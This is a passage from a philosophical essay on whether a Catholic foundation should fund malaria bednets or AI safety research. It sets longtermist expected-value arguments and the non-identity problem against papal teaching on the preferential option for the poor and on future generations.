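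A defender of the argument can answer that she doesn't have to prove any of this, because a small probability of a safe future is enough. Suppose the trustees are 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 10 per cent for ever, but think there is a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.01 per cent after this century. The expected future then contains about 1.1 × 10¹² lives, and the AI grant saves 1,100 of them. The nets save at least as many only if the trustees put the chance of the safe future at about one in a thousand or less. Thornley, in *Summary*, reasons similarly, obtaining 10¹⁴ lives from a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity survives another billion years. Wilkinson, too, thinks that Chappell (2023) has answered Thorstad persuasively.

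This is a good answer to anyone who claims to know that the risk will never fall. But the trustees would then have to tell the bishop that humanity probably has a short future, in which the nets would have done more good, and that they funded AI research because an unlikely long future outweighs it. They could no longer say that they funded it because humanity has a vast future ahead of it. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with people who dislike such reasoning, and they included the lower estimates so that the case would not depend entirely on tiny probabilities of speculative scenarios.

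### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Researchers can compare villages that have nets with villages that don't, but they have no similar way to measure the grant's effect on the probability of extinction. A critic may therefore say that 10⁻⁹ is not an estimate, and that someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could have written 10⁻¹³.

A small probability can still be well founded. Astronomers have tracked more than 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, through a survey that NASA began in 1996. The survey had cost 71 million dollars by 2012, and Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each million cut the risk of extinction by about five in a trillion. That estimate is much smaller than 10⁻⁹ but more reliable, because people have observed how often large asteroids arrive, whereas the AI figure has no such record to support it.

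Defenders reply that people can estimate a tiny probability by multiplying larger ones. Nobody has an intuition about 10⁻⁸, but a trustee can form a view on whether AI has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and on whether a billion dollars would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. She can also ask what she would have to believe for the nets to be the better choice. Greaves and MacAskill give an example with 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a billion dollars removing only 0.001 per cent of that chance. The million would then save 10 expected lives. They consider it unreasonable to hold these beliefs together but admit that the issue is contentious. Their judgement is convincing about the chance of catastrophe, given what AI researchers say, but less convincing about what money can achieve, because there is little evidence to contradict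 a sceptic.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related point about the first of those inputs. It concludes that doubts about AI catastrophe may make work on poverty and global health relatively more attractive, because many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century.

The trustees might prefer to give a range instead of a single estimate. If they think the grant cuts the risk by between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁷, then with 10¹⁴ future lives it saves between 10 and 10 million lives in expectation, and the 200 lives saved by the nets fall inside that range. On one account of reasoning with such ranges, one option is better only if it has the higher expected value at every point in the range. Neither grant would pass that test, so the trustees could decide on other grounds, such as the option for the poor. Greaves and MacAskill don't think a reasonable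 range would extend so low, but they are less sure of this than of their view about single estimates. This may be the easiest position to defend for a Catholic trustee who accepts expected value in general but still wants to choose the nets.

The grant might also do harm. For example, testing could reassure a company enough to release a dangerous system sooner. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be too pessimistic to think safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems right, but the chance of harm still reduces the grant's expected benefit. If a grant has a 55 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 10⁻⁸ and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is 10⁻⁹.

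Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, observes that it is hard to find examples of people successfully predicting the effects of their choices even centuries ahead. Greaves and MacAskill describe a similar worry: people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future would probably have overlooked science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. They reply that people must still act on the best estimates they have, and that ignorance of the future does not make every estimate equally good. They also argue that extinction is permanent, but survival lasts only as long as later risks allow, so the value of preventing extinction now depends on which row of the table applies.

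Estimation error is a further reason for caution. The Effective Altruism Forum post *strong longtermism is simply correct* mentions estimates of 10⁵⁸ future people, and a commenter objected that the expected value of a particular action must account for estimation error. A funder would normally trust a spectacular forecast from an applicant with no track record less than a modest one, and might reasonably treat astronomical estimates the same way.

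### Whether to follow the numbers at very long odds

Even if the trustees knew that the true figure was 10⁻⁹, they might hesitate to let 200 people die for so small a chance. Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the willingness to accept such gambles however small the probability. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

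Refusing a minute chance of an enormous prize is hard to defend. Imagine a long series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit and ends with such a chance. At each step the probability of winning falls very slightly and the prize becomes much larger, so each gamble seems better than the one before. Someone who prefers the certain benefit to the last gamble must either turn down a far bigger prize at some step because of a tiny drop in probability, or have inconsistent preferences. Beckstead admits that he has no solution. He recommends that people keep using their conflicting principles "tastefully", which gives the trustees little specific guidance.

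Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities may not be small enough to cause the problem. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. They estimate that a society spending a billion dollars on AI safety would be acting on a larger probability. They are less confident about individual donors, and the foundation's one in a billion is closer to a donor's odds than to a society's. Wearing a seatbelt for one mile reduces a driver's risk of death by roughly one in a billion, although Greaves and MacAskill note that drivers may not wear seatbelts for this reason. The trustees could reply that a thousand grants like theirs would together cut the risk by one in a million, which is a fair reply if other funders are making such grants.

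### Effects missing from the comparison

Bednets may also have long-term effects. A child who survives malaria may have children and contribute to her country's economy, and those effects may continue for generations. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately leave such effects out of their figure for bednets. They say it is possible, though unlikely, that distributing nets is the best way to improve the far future. Beckstead likewise excludes what he calls "ripple effects" from his comparison, and thinks nobody knows how large they are. Leaving these effects out of the figure of 200 therefore favours the AI grant. If the nets improved humanity's long-term prospects even very slightly, the same multiplication that produced 100,000 lives for the AI grant would raise the total for the nets.

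The AI figure also depends on how much other people are spending. Greaves and MacAskill report that in 2020 the only major foundation with a focus on AI safety was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They call this neglect "crucial" to their argument, because the first million dollars spent in a field usually does more than the thousandth million. Trustees deciding now should ask the applicant what their money would fund that nobody else would pay for. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, also warn that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, not the case for investing much more widely in its priorities.

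Greaves and MacAskill try to derive a duty from better results. They argue that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint forbids it and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. To show that tiny benefits to each of many people can create a duty, they mention a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War and a citizen deciding whether to vote. But they concede in a footnote that neither person gives up a chance to save many identified people, and that this may make the choice between the near and the far future different. The trustees know where the children in the malaria region live and what is likely to kill them, though not their names.

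## Deciding whether future people count among the poor

The AI applicant cannot name or locate the people her work would save. She can still argue that the preferential option supports her, because some people born in later centuries will be poor, and a Catholic who cares about the poor has no obvious reason to care only about those alive now. If she is right, the trustees are choosing between two groups of poor people instead of between the poor and everyone else.

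### Three groups in one sum

The astronomical argument adds together people in very different situations. They include today's poor, such as the children in the malaria region; the future poor, such as a girl born in 2120 in a river delta that the sea is flooding; and possible people whose only loss would be never to exist. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone in 2050, the girl in the delta would be in the last group, because she would never be born and so would never be poor.

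Someone can therefore make two separate but easily confused claims on the same girl's behalf. One is that, if she lives, people today should not have left her a ruined country. The other is that people today owe it to her to make sure she is born. A village school should have desks ready for the pupils who will start next year, but it owes nothing to children the villagers decide not to have.

Most of the lives credited to the AI grant count only if possible people have a claim to be born. Wealth also makes no difference to the total, so a rich future person adds as much to it as a poor one. Longtermists hope that humanity's future will be prosperous as well as long. If it is, most of the people they count will not need an option for the poor.

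### Why the future poor qualify

The definitions of poverty in the Church's texts all describe the condition of someone who exists, since only an existing person can lack food, freedom or a hearing. In paragraph 52 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, Leo XIV (2026) also links dignity to existence, writing that it belongs to every human being "simply by virtue of existing", because God has willed, created and loved that person. Catholics hold that the right to life begins at conception, but an embryo already exists, unlike someone who is never conceived.

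Catholic practice also counts against the idea that possible people have a claim to be born. The Church honours priests, monks and nuns who give up having children. If never being conceived were a form of deprivation, every nun would have deprived her possible children of everything, which Catholics don't believe. It doesn't follow that extinction would be acceptable. Nuns rely on other people to have children, and humanity might have a duty to continue even though no particular couple has a duty to have a fourth child. But it would be odd to count a fourth child who is never conceived among the poor.

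The future poor will be in need, and living later does not weaken their claim. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later, radiation from the tank kills and injures thousands of people. None of them existed when he made his choice, and Parfit assumes that this makes no moral difference. Similarly, a bishop who sells the land around a parish clinic fails the poor who will need it in thirty years, including those not yet born.

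### A problem about who will be born

The technician's choice does not affect who is born, but most large decisions do. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Parfit explains it with a community that must choose between two energy policies. Both are safe for two centuries, but the riskier one slightly raises people's standard of living during that time and may cause a disaster afterwards. The community chooses it, and two hundred years later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands.

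Choosing the risky policy seems plainly bad for the victims of the disaster. But the policy also changed people's lives in small ways, so they married different partners or conceived children at different times, and a child conceived in a different month would have been a different child. Even the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early, affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. These effects spread, so after two centuries probably nobody alive would also have been born under the safe policy. If the victims' lives were worth living despite the disaster, the risky policy was not worse for them, because they would never have existed without it.

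Parfit rejects the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody, which someone might use to conclude that the community did nothing wrong. He is sure there is some objection to the risky policy, and he is inclined to think it just as strong as it would be if the same people were going to exist either way. To test this, he compares two medical programmes and supposes there is money for only one. Doctors could treat pregnant women, so that 1,000 children a year escape a handicap. Or they could advise women to delay conception by two months, so that 1,000 healthy children are born each year instead of 1,000 different children with the same handicap. He judges the programmes equally worthwhile, although he knows people who disagree.

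A Catholic can reach a similar result more directly. The option is based on need, so a poor person does not have to show that she would otherwise have been better off. Many poor people alive today owe their existence to past injustice. A Brazilian woman whose enslaved ancestors were shipped across the Atlantic would not have been born otherwise, but no bishop would tell her that her poverty gives her no claim. The girl in the delta may likewise owe her existence to the policies that flooded it. Her need will be just as real, and people who can foresee it have a reason to prevent it.

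This answer does not work for extinction. If the only duty were to see that nobody is poor, extinction would fulfil it, since nobody would be left in need. That is absurd, so Catholics must also object to extinction on other grounds, such as the deaths it would involve or the arguments followers of Thomas Aquinas have offered.

A longtermist could instead appeal to Parfit and argue that if an act can be wrong without a victim, causing extinction might be wrong because of all the lives that never happen. But both of his medical programmes lead to the same number of births, and someone can prefer that children be healthy without believing that more children are always better. He leaves open whether causing a person to exist can benefit that person. Theories that count every extra life as a gain also face an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* says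 that at least some of the theories that explain how an act can be wrong though bad for no one lead to the "repugnant conclusion" that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everyone lives very well. People committed to the poor should find this especially unwelcome, because an enormous increase in the number of people with almost nothing would count as progress.

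### What Francis wrote about the poor of the future

The papal text closest to the trustees' question is *Laudato si* (Francis, 2015), an encyclical on the environment. In paragraph 158, Francis derives the option from the common good, arguing that where many people lack basic rights, the common good requires solidarity with the poorest. In paragraph 159, he extends the common good to future generations. He calls solidarity with them "a basic question of justice" because the world also belongs to them, and he quotes the Portuguese bishops, who describe the environment as on loan to each generation. In these two paragraphs, both the poor and future people have claims under the common good, but Francis mentions the option only for the poor.

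In paragraph 162, Francis asks readers to keep in mind both the poor of the future and the poor of the present, whose lives are short and who "cannot keep on waiting". The applicant can fairly quote this, since a pope is describing people not yet born as poor and asking Catholics to think about them. But Francis wrote the sentence to correct readers who worry about the environment. He assumes they already have the future poor in mind, and he reminds them of the living. Just before this, he says that people who cannot think seriously about future generations also fail to consider those whom development has left out. He traces both failures to the same narrow self-interest, so he doesn't support excusing one by pointing to the other.

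Francis doesn't say who should come first if the two groups compete for the same money. His reason for urgency applies most obviously to the living, because a child with malaria may die within days, while people who want to help the poor of 2120 will usually have other opportunities. The applicant could reasonably reply that a permanent AI dictatorship would remove those opportunities, but she would need to show that her work makes one less likely.

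His discussion of climate policy is more definite. In paragraph 170 he objects to plans that would require poor countries to cut emissions as much as industrial ones, because the burden would fall on the poor. In paragraph 172 he says that poor countries must give priority to ending extreme poverty, although they must also develop cleaner energy with help from richer countries. Francis wanted urgent action on climate for the sake of future generations, but not at the expense of today's poor. If the trustees follow him, they will ask who would go without to fund the AI research.

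Two other remarks in these paragraphs are easy to misuse. In paragraph 161 Francis writes that people can no longer meet doomsday predictions with "irony or disdain". An AI safety group would like to quote this, but he was writing about consumption and environmental damage, and was worried about people who will have to live among the "debris, desolation and filth". An opponent of the group might quote his complaint in paragraph 159 about seeing reality in a "purely utilitarian way", but by this he means using efficiency and productivity only for one's own benefit, which is close to the opposite of what longtermists recommend.

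### Future generations in *Magnifica Humanitas*

In paragraph 76, Leo XIV says that people who make decisions about data, algorithms, platforms and AI must consider the effects on all peoples and on future generations, as well as the immediate benefit to a few. He writes in paragraph 65 that every person has a right to use the earth's goods "both now and in the future". In paragraphs 83 and 84, he makes responsibility toward future generations part of justice and says that something is not true progress if it damages the living conditions of those who come later. Paragraph 63 is weaker support for the applicant than it might appear, because it does not mention future generations. He complains there that politicians who abandon a long-term perspective bring the language of the common good into disrepute, but he is worried about inequality and division.

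In paragraph 67, Leo XIV speaks of a responsibility toward "the poor and future generations". These groups may overlap, just as someone can reserve seats for "children and the sick" knowing that some children are sick. But in paragraph 78, after recalling the preferential option, he lists the most vulnerable as the poor, migrants, refugees, displaced people, victims of violence and people on the margins of society. He does not include future generations. The most natural reading is that he thinks Catholics owe justice to everyone who will follow them, but doesn't regard all of those people as poor.

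In these paragraphs Leo XIV writes about duties to future people, but he never estimates how many there will be or suggests that the duty grows with their number. In paragraph 61 he says that adding individual goods together cannot explain the common good. He also quotes a recent Vatican declaration that every person has "an infinite dignity", and explains the phrase as meaning that God's love for each person is unconditional. It therefore concerns the respect that everyone deserves and does not measure the value of a life. Even if it did, it could not be used to compare populations by size, because a trillion times infinity is no larger than infinity.

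He says nothing about numbers, but that does not rule out using them. A Catholic rescue service with one helicopter would send it to a shipwreck with fifty survivors before one with five, and nothing in the encyclical forbids this. A longtermist may therefore argue that numbers matter among people who will exist. But nothing in these paragraphs supports a claim on behalf of people who will never exist if humanity dies out.

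### People with no vote, money or voice

The applicant's best argument uses the Church's broad definition of poverty. The bishops at Puebla counted exclusion from social and political life as part of being poor. Leo XIV repeats the statement that women who suffer exclusion and violence are "doubly poor", since they are often less able to defend their rights. In *Dilexi te*, he links the poor with "those who are lowly and powerless". When he presented his encyclical on AI, he said he had heard "the silence of those who have no voice when decisions are made".

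People who are not yet born have less of a voice than anyone alive. A landless labourer can march, strike, vote or complain to a priest. People who will live in the twenty-third century can't do any of these things or hire a lobbyist, although decisions about AI this decade may determine whether they live freely. If being powerless makes people poor, they would seem to be the poorest of all. Extinction would then be the worst thing the powerful could do to them, because a few companies and governments would have gambled with everyone's chance to live, and nobody would be left to object. Catholics believe that life is a gift from God, so they should be slower than most people to dismiss this concern.

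But having no voice does not by itself make someone poor. A baby born to rich parents cannot vote or speak, and nobody counts her among the poor. The heirs to a great fortune in 2200 have no more say today than people who will be born in a slum that year. If having no say now were enough, the poor would include almost everyone who will ever live, and a preference for the poor would no longer give the hungry any priority.

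Voiceless people first need somebody to speak for them. The trustees could ask one trustee to argue for future people, as a court appoints a guardian for a child. This would take future people's powerlessness seriously without deciding in advance who gets the money. The risk is that future people can't correct someone who claims to represent them, whereas a mother in the malaria region can tell the trustees that they have misunderstood her.

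Extinction raises a further difficulty because it would leave nobody alive in 2200 to be poor. A bad decision can wrong the people it leaves hungry, whenever they live, but the trustees could not condemn extinction as a failure to help the poor of 2200. They could still condemn it on other grounds, since it might be a terrible wrong to those it kills or to God, or a terrible wrong without a victim, if Parfit is right that wrongs do not need victims.

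### Christian love for humanity's future

Wygnanski (2024), a Catholic priest and theologian, argues in *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger’s Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity’s Future* that Christians can love people of the distant future, whether or not those people are poor. He draws on the early writings of Ratzinger, who later became Pope Benedict XVI. Wygnanski posted an earlier essay, *Called to Share the Father’s Love for Humanity’s Future*, on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 under the name Peter Wyg.

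Wygnanski begins by observing that people may agree the future matters and still do nothing about it, because future people cannot return a favour, are hard to sympathise with, and matter less to them than family and country. He thinks that hope for a perfect society will not change this, since the people who work for it will never live in it. Ratzinger compared such hopes to the fruit that always hung just out of Tantalus's reach in the Greek myth. Christians instead hope for eternal life with God, which they believe can begin now. They also believe they belong to the Body of Christ, a community that includes people of every age. Wygnanski argues that someone who takes this seriously is bound by love to those who come later, "no matter how far into the future God wills them to be".

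Wygnanski wants to help people act on a moral standard and says he is not trying to prove the standard itself. He also says that people can see the value of avoiding catastrophe without accepting longtermism unquestioningly. An AI safety group could therefore cite him to explain why a Catholic might care about its work, but not to support the astronomical sum.

*Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future* recalls God's promise that Abraham's descendants would be as numerous as the stars, notes that astronomers now know of at least two trillion galaxies, and refers to "potential trillions of descendants". But it does not multiply these descendants by a probability. It expresses the hope that a long future will bring new saints, deeper theology, and kinds of prayer and music that nobody can yet imagine, none of which increases in proportion to population.

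He also hopes that those descendants will come to know God, and the value of this could grow with their number. A Catholic who believes that every soul can live for ever might base an argument from astronomical numbers of future people on that hope. She would then have to explain why Christians should not always put having more children ahead of feeding those already born. Wygnanski does not make this argument, and the Church's respect for celibacy counts against it.

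His comparison with parental love is a better guide to his meaning. He borrows from Jonathan Schell, who wrote against nuclear weapons, the idea of a love that begins before a child exists and "only wants him to be". This love for a possible person goes further than the option does, and it helps explain why a Christian might grieve at the thought of humanity's end. But parents who long for another baby should not let the daughter they already have go hungry so that they can afford five more. If care for future people resembles parental love, existing people's needs still come first. The trustees then have a reason to want humanity to survive, but very little reason to give more weight to a larger future population.

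Some Christians doubt that humanity could destroy itself. In the comments on *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, a former Catholic argued that Christ's promise to return and judge the living implies that some people will still be alive then. The priest replied that humanity might fail to live up to God's hopes, just as individuals can. His critic answered that Scripture includes the teaching that some individuals will be lost, but no such teaching about the species. A funder does not have to settle this, because even if God guarantees that humanity will survive, AI could still leave billions destitute, and they would be the future poor.

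### What the trustees may count

If the trustees count today's poor and the future poor under the option, they may still exclude people whose only loss would be never existing. On the lowest population estimate, the AI grant saves 100,000 lives in expectation. Almost all of them would then not count, because they belong to people who would exist only if extinction were prevented. The trustees could still count the people an extinction would kill, many of whom would be poor.

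The AI takeover or permanent dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill describe could still make the number of future poor people large. Suppose that such a regime would keep ten billion people in poverty each century who would otherwise have had enough, and that the grant reduces the probability of the regime by 10⁻⁹. If the regime lasted a million years, it would impoverish 10¹⁴ people, and the grant would reduce the expected number of poor people by 100,000. If the regime had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in each century, it would last ten centuries on average, and the grant would reduce the expected number by only 100.

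The trustees cannot directly compare these figures with the 200 lives the nets would save, since escaping poverty is not the same as escaping death. The figures also depend on an untested assumption about the grant. But they change what the applicant has to prove. She can no longer rely on the population of a settled galaxy, and must explain how her work makes lasting, widespread poverty less likely. Her policy staff may have a better answer than her researchers if closer oversight would stop a few companies from gaining control over everyone else.

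Other projects could also help the future poor. A programme that eliminated malaria from the region would protect children born there for generations, and the trustees could check its progress within a few years. The malaria applicant should also have to say what benefits will remain after the nets wear out.

The trustees should also ask whether the people they hope to protect will be poor. Wygnanski cites Kant's observation that only later generations have the good fortune to live in the building that earlier ones worked on. If families in the malaria region go without nets for the sake of future people who turn out to be comfortable, the poor will have sacrificed for the security of people better off than themselves.

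## Choosing how strong the priority of the poor is

The trustees now know whose claims the option covers, but they still have to decide what putting those claims "first" means. A hospital that treats the sickest patient first may still treat everyone by evening, whereas the creditor who comes first in a bankruptcy may leave nothing for the rest. The Church's texts leave the choice open. They give some support to each of at least five readings, which lead to different decisions about the million dollars.

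### Absolute precedence

Absolute precedence puts any claim of the poor above any benefit to others. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like a dictionary, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Chrysostom's rule of feeding the hungry before adorning the altar comes closest to supporting this view. A defender can also cite Leo XIV's call in *Dilexi te* for a "radical choice" on behalf of the weakest, though Leo also denies that the preference is exclusive.

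On this reading, the whole million goes to the nets. Whether the future holds a hundred trillion people or ten billion times as many makes no difference, because people who are never born are not poor. Every later year's million also goes to the poor, for as long as any poor person could gain anything from it.

Absolute precedence has absurd results when the gain to the poor is trivial. Suppose the foundation could either give one poor man a slightly thicker blanket or repair a failing dam above a prosperous town. Absolute precedence would require it to give the blanket. A defender could reply that only serious claims of the poor take precedence, but that replaces absolute precedence with a threshold.

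Absolute precedence also gives the trustees no way to compare a likely benefit to some poor people with an unlikely benefit to many more. Both applicants can claim to serve the poor, because an AI catastrophe would kill poor people along with everyone else. The trustees might try giving precedence to people they can locate, such as the children in the malaria region. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, rejects this because it would require them to sacrifice any number of unknown people to save one known person.

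### A priority weight

A priority weight multiplies benefits to the poor by a finite number. The American bishops' call for the greatest response to the greatest needs supports this reading, because the response grows with the need. A finite weight also matches the views of many people, who would spend more to save a poor family's home than a rich family's holiday house, but not an unlimited amount more.

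The trustees divide the expected lives saved by the AI grant by the 200 lives saved by the nets to find the weight above which the nets are the better choice. The table uses the earlier assumption that the AI grant cuts extinction risk by 10⁻⁹.

| Expected future lives | Expected lives saved by the AI grant | Weight at which the nets draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 100 | 0.5 |
| 10¹² | 1,000 | 5 |
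| 10¹⁴ | 100,000 | 500 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 billion | 5 million |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 5 trillion |

With 10¹¹ future lives, the nets come out ahead without any special priority for the poor. With 10¹⁴, they come out ahead only if the lives of the poor are given a weight of 500. A coastguard who applied that weight would leave 499 office workers to drown to save one poor fisherman. With 10²⁴, the weight must be five trillion. One poor person's life would then count for more than the lives of everyone else on Earth, which in practice gives the poor absolute precedence.

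A more believable weight of 10 makes the 200 lives count as 2,000. The AI grant still wins if the expected number of future lives is above two trillion, which it would be if humanity faces a constant extinction risk below 0.5 per cent a century. The trustees' decision would therefore depend on how dangerous the distant future is, which they cannot know. They could choose a higher weight, but an applicant could always offset it by claiming a larger future population.

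To favor the nets, the weight also has to apply only to the lives they save. Suppose one in every 500 of the 100,000 lives saved by the AI grant belonged to a poor person and received the same weight. The AI grant would then save 200 poor lives in expectation, as many as the nets, plus many other lives, so no weight could make the nets the better choice. The trustees can avoid this by replying that people who would otherwise never exist have no claim under the option, but that reply removes most of the lives from the AI grant's total, so a much smaller weight would be enough to favor the nets.

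Giving extra weight to the poor works best when the competing benefits are roughly the same size as theirs, as they are when the trustees count only people now living. It cannot ensure that the poor take priority when the competing benefits add up without limit.

### A threshold of basic need

A threshold puts everyone's basic needs ahead of other aims. In paragraph 83 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that "minimum conditions are required for enabling every person and people to flourish". The American bishops' ranking of basic needs above luxuries and Paul VI's teaching on surplus goods also imply a threshold. A threshold avoids the blanket problem because the poor man's claim no longer takes priority once he is warm enough.

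A child who may die because her parents cannot afford a bed net is below any reasonable threshold. How the foundation may spend the million dollars depends on how much of the duty to meet basic needs falls on it. If basic needs must be met everywhere before anyone funds anything else, AI research, universities and cathedrals would all have to wait for decades. If each giver only has to contribute a fair share, the foundation can hire AI researchers once it has contributed its share.

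A fair share may be too little if other donors don't give theirs. If two children are drowning in a pond and one of the two adults beside it walks away, the other can hardly save one child and then leave because she has done her half. But a foundation that tried to make up for every other donor's neglect would fund only emergency relief. The texts don't specify how much of the shortfall the foundation should fill, so the trustees will have to judge.

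A threshold must also cover threats other than malaria. Protection from being killed in a catastrophe is as basic a need as protection from malaria, and the AI applicant may fairly say so. She would then have to compare her effect on basic needs with that of the nets, without counting the happiness of people who are already secure.

The trustees also need to decide whether anything can override the threshold. Hupfer explains why this matters in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, a summary of her *Journal of Applied Philosophy* article on how to balance concern for humanity's future with the needs of people alive today. She cites Greaves and MacAskill's estimates that 100 dollars saves 0.025 lives if spent on bednets and a trillion if spent on preventing an AI takeover. The second estimate assumes 10²⁴ future lives. With 10¹⁴, it falls to 100 lives saved, which is still 4,000 times the figure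 for bednets.

One donor who follows these figures does little damage, but Hupfer objects that many donors repeatedly making the same choice would systematically neglect the people most in need, particularly in low-income countries. She compares this to a law that does not mention a minority but steadily directs resources to the minority's neighbours. After ten years the minority is much worse off, and she thinks this could reasonably be called a serious harm, even though nobody intended it or took anything the minority already had.

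Longtermists typically argue that their projects do no serious harm in the short term. Hupfer doubts that a rule against serious harm can protect people in need. If the rule is absolute, repeatedly prioritizing the far future is wrong and longtermism fails. If very high stakes can override it, tens of trillions of possible lives will always be enough. She concludes that longtermists must either accept the neglect of people in need today or find a new principle that allows some priority for present people, and she rejects several candidates.

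Hupfer predicts neglect if longtermism becomes widespread, and a single million-dollar grant will not cause that. The trustees can still ask what would happen to the malaria region if every Catholic foundation reasoned as they do. Her dilemma also shows why the threshold should not have an exception for "very high stakes", since the interests of trillions of future people would immediately qualify. The trustees could instead allow an exception only when more people would otherwise fall below the threshold. For example, a relief agency might take money from a feeding programme to stop an epidemic that would leave far more people hungry.

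### Limits on adding up small claims

The astronomical argument adds up tiny benefits to a vast number of people until they outweigh large benefits to a few. Some philosophers object to adding up benefits this way. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of a driverless train heading towards an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but this will make all the passengers late. With enough passengers, their combined inconvenience may be a greater harm than one death, yet it seems clear that the bystander must stop the train however many there are.

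There are two main explanations for this. One is that nobody experiences the combined inconvenience, since each passenger is only a little late. The other is that weighing trivial complaints against the claim of a man facing death disrespects him. On the strictest views, people must compare claims one at a time and meet the strongest. More moderate views allow people to add up weaker claims if each is close enough in strength to the strongest, so a doctor may save ten people from paralysis instead of one from death, but may not spare a million people headaches instead.

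*Magnifica Humanitas* offers some support. In paragraph 58, Leo XIV writes that "it is individuals that matter, each and every person, together with their families". He says that political proclamations in favour of a population are worthless unless they lead to the flourishing of persons. In paragraphs 60 and 61, he treats the common good as a "plus" that goes beyond individual benefits and comes from people's dependence on one another.

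These paragraphs do not settle the matter, however. In paragraph 61, Leo criticises people who think everyone can benefit if each pursues only his own progress, which is not what longtermists believe. A longtermist could even use the paragraph to argue that if humanity's shared life is worth more than the sum of its parts, its destruction would be worse than the sum of the deaths. That is a reason to fear extinction, but it does not support multiplying by 10¹⁴, because a good that is not a sum need not grow with the number of people who share it.

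Heikkinen applies limits on adding to a case very like the trustees'. Sarah can give a million dollars either to GiveDirectly, which would transfer cash to about a thousand extremely poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI. The cash would bring each household a large and certain benefit, while the research would give each of a vast number of future people a tiny chance of a large benefit. Heikkinen argues that, on the most plausible views that limit adding, Sarah should give to GiveDirectly.

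Heikkinen adds that preventing extinction mostly gives people the benefit of existing, which is plausibly smaller than the benefit of escaping extreme poverty. On this account, the claims behind the astronomical argument are weak both because the benefit is smaller, as with the headaches, and because the odds of providing it are long. Someone who denies that existence is a benefit at all, as many Catholics might, has even less reason to let these claims outweigh a poor family's.

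Curran removes the future people from the example. Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and his donation would halve it. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. Curran argues that Arthur must pay for the treatment, and she considers two ways someone might disagree.

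Arthur could look at each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Each patient will almost certainly die without his help, while his help would lower each citizen's risk by one in two million. To test whether such small claims can count against large ones, Curran imagines that Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. Harry would run a very small risk of being killed by a car if he crossed, but he would be wrong not to cross. Curran argues that if so small a risk doesn't excuse one person for leaving someone to die, many people facing such risks cannot combine them to outweigh the patients' claims.

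Or Arthur could look at the deaths he expects to result. If the 100 million risks were independent, like the risks of a rare disease, he could expect his donation to save about 50 people. But an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or no one. Arthur is almost certain that his donation will save no one, so he cannot tell the patients that he let them die to save fifty others.

Unlike Arthur's treatment, the nets go mostly to children who would have survived anyway. Suppose the trustees' million protects 400,000 people and lowers each person's risk of death by one in 2,000. This is still 500,000 times the one-in-a-billion reduction that the AI grant offers each person now alive. Malaria deaths are also independent enough of one another that the trustees can reasonably expect the nets to save about 200 people. Both the reduction in each person's risk and the number of people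 expected to survive therefore favour the nets.

Limits on adding weaken the case for AI risk work more than a threshold does, because they apply to small chances of saving living people as well as to the trillions of future people. Curran allows an exception for projects that people can reasonably expect to save somebody. She answers the objection that her example starts from an unusually low risk by arguing that the initial risk matters less than how much a donation reduces it. An applicant working on AI risk therefore can't answer her just by persuading the trustees that catastrophe is likely.

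This reading has a serious problem. Suppose a disaster is certain unless a million donors each pay for one part of a defence, and each part lowers the risk by one in a million. If every donor compares only the claims that bear on her own donation, each will refuse and everyone will die. Curran's supporters could reply that the donors should judge their donations together. But then the trustees would have to ask whether their grant belongs to such a joint effort, and a one-in-a-billion reduction might be a reasonable contribution to one.

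In the case of Sarah, Heikkinen treats the strongest individual claim as only one part of what makes an act right, to avoid sacrificing any number of unknown people for one known person. Heikkinen therefore assumes that the research does not have an overwhelmingly higher expected value than the cash, but in the astronomical argument the difference in expected value is overwhelming. 10²⁴ lives may therefore override a flexible limit on adding, just as they override a priority weight, while a strict limit would forbid many ordinary ways of saving lives.

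Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to argue against these views than to adapt their own position to them, since so many of their projects involve small benefits or small chances for a very large number of people. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran similarly finds longtermism largely incompatible with contractualism, a theory concerned with how acts affect individuals and whether people can justify those acts to them.

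### The standpoint of the poor

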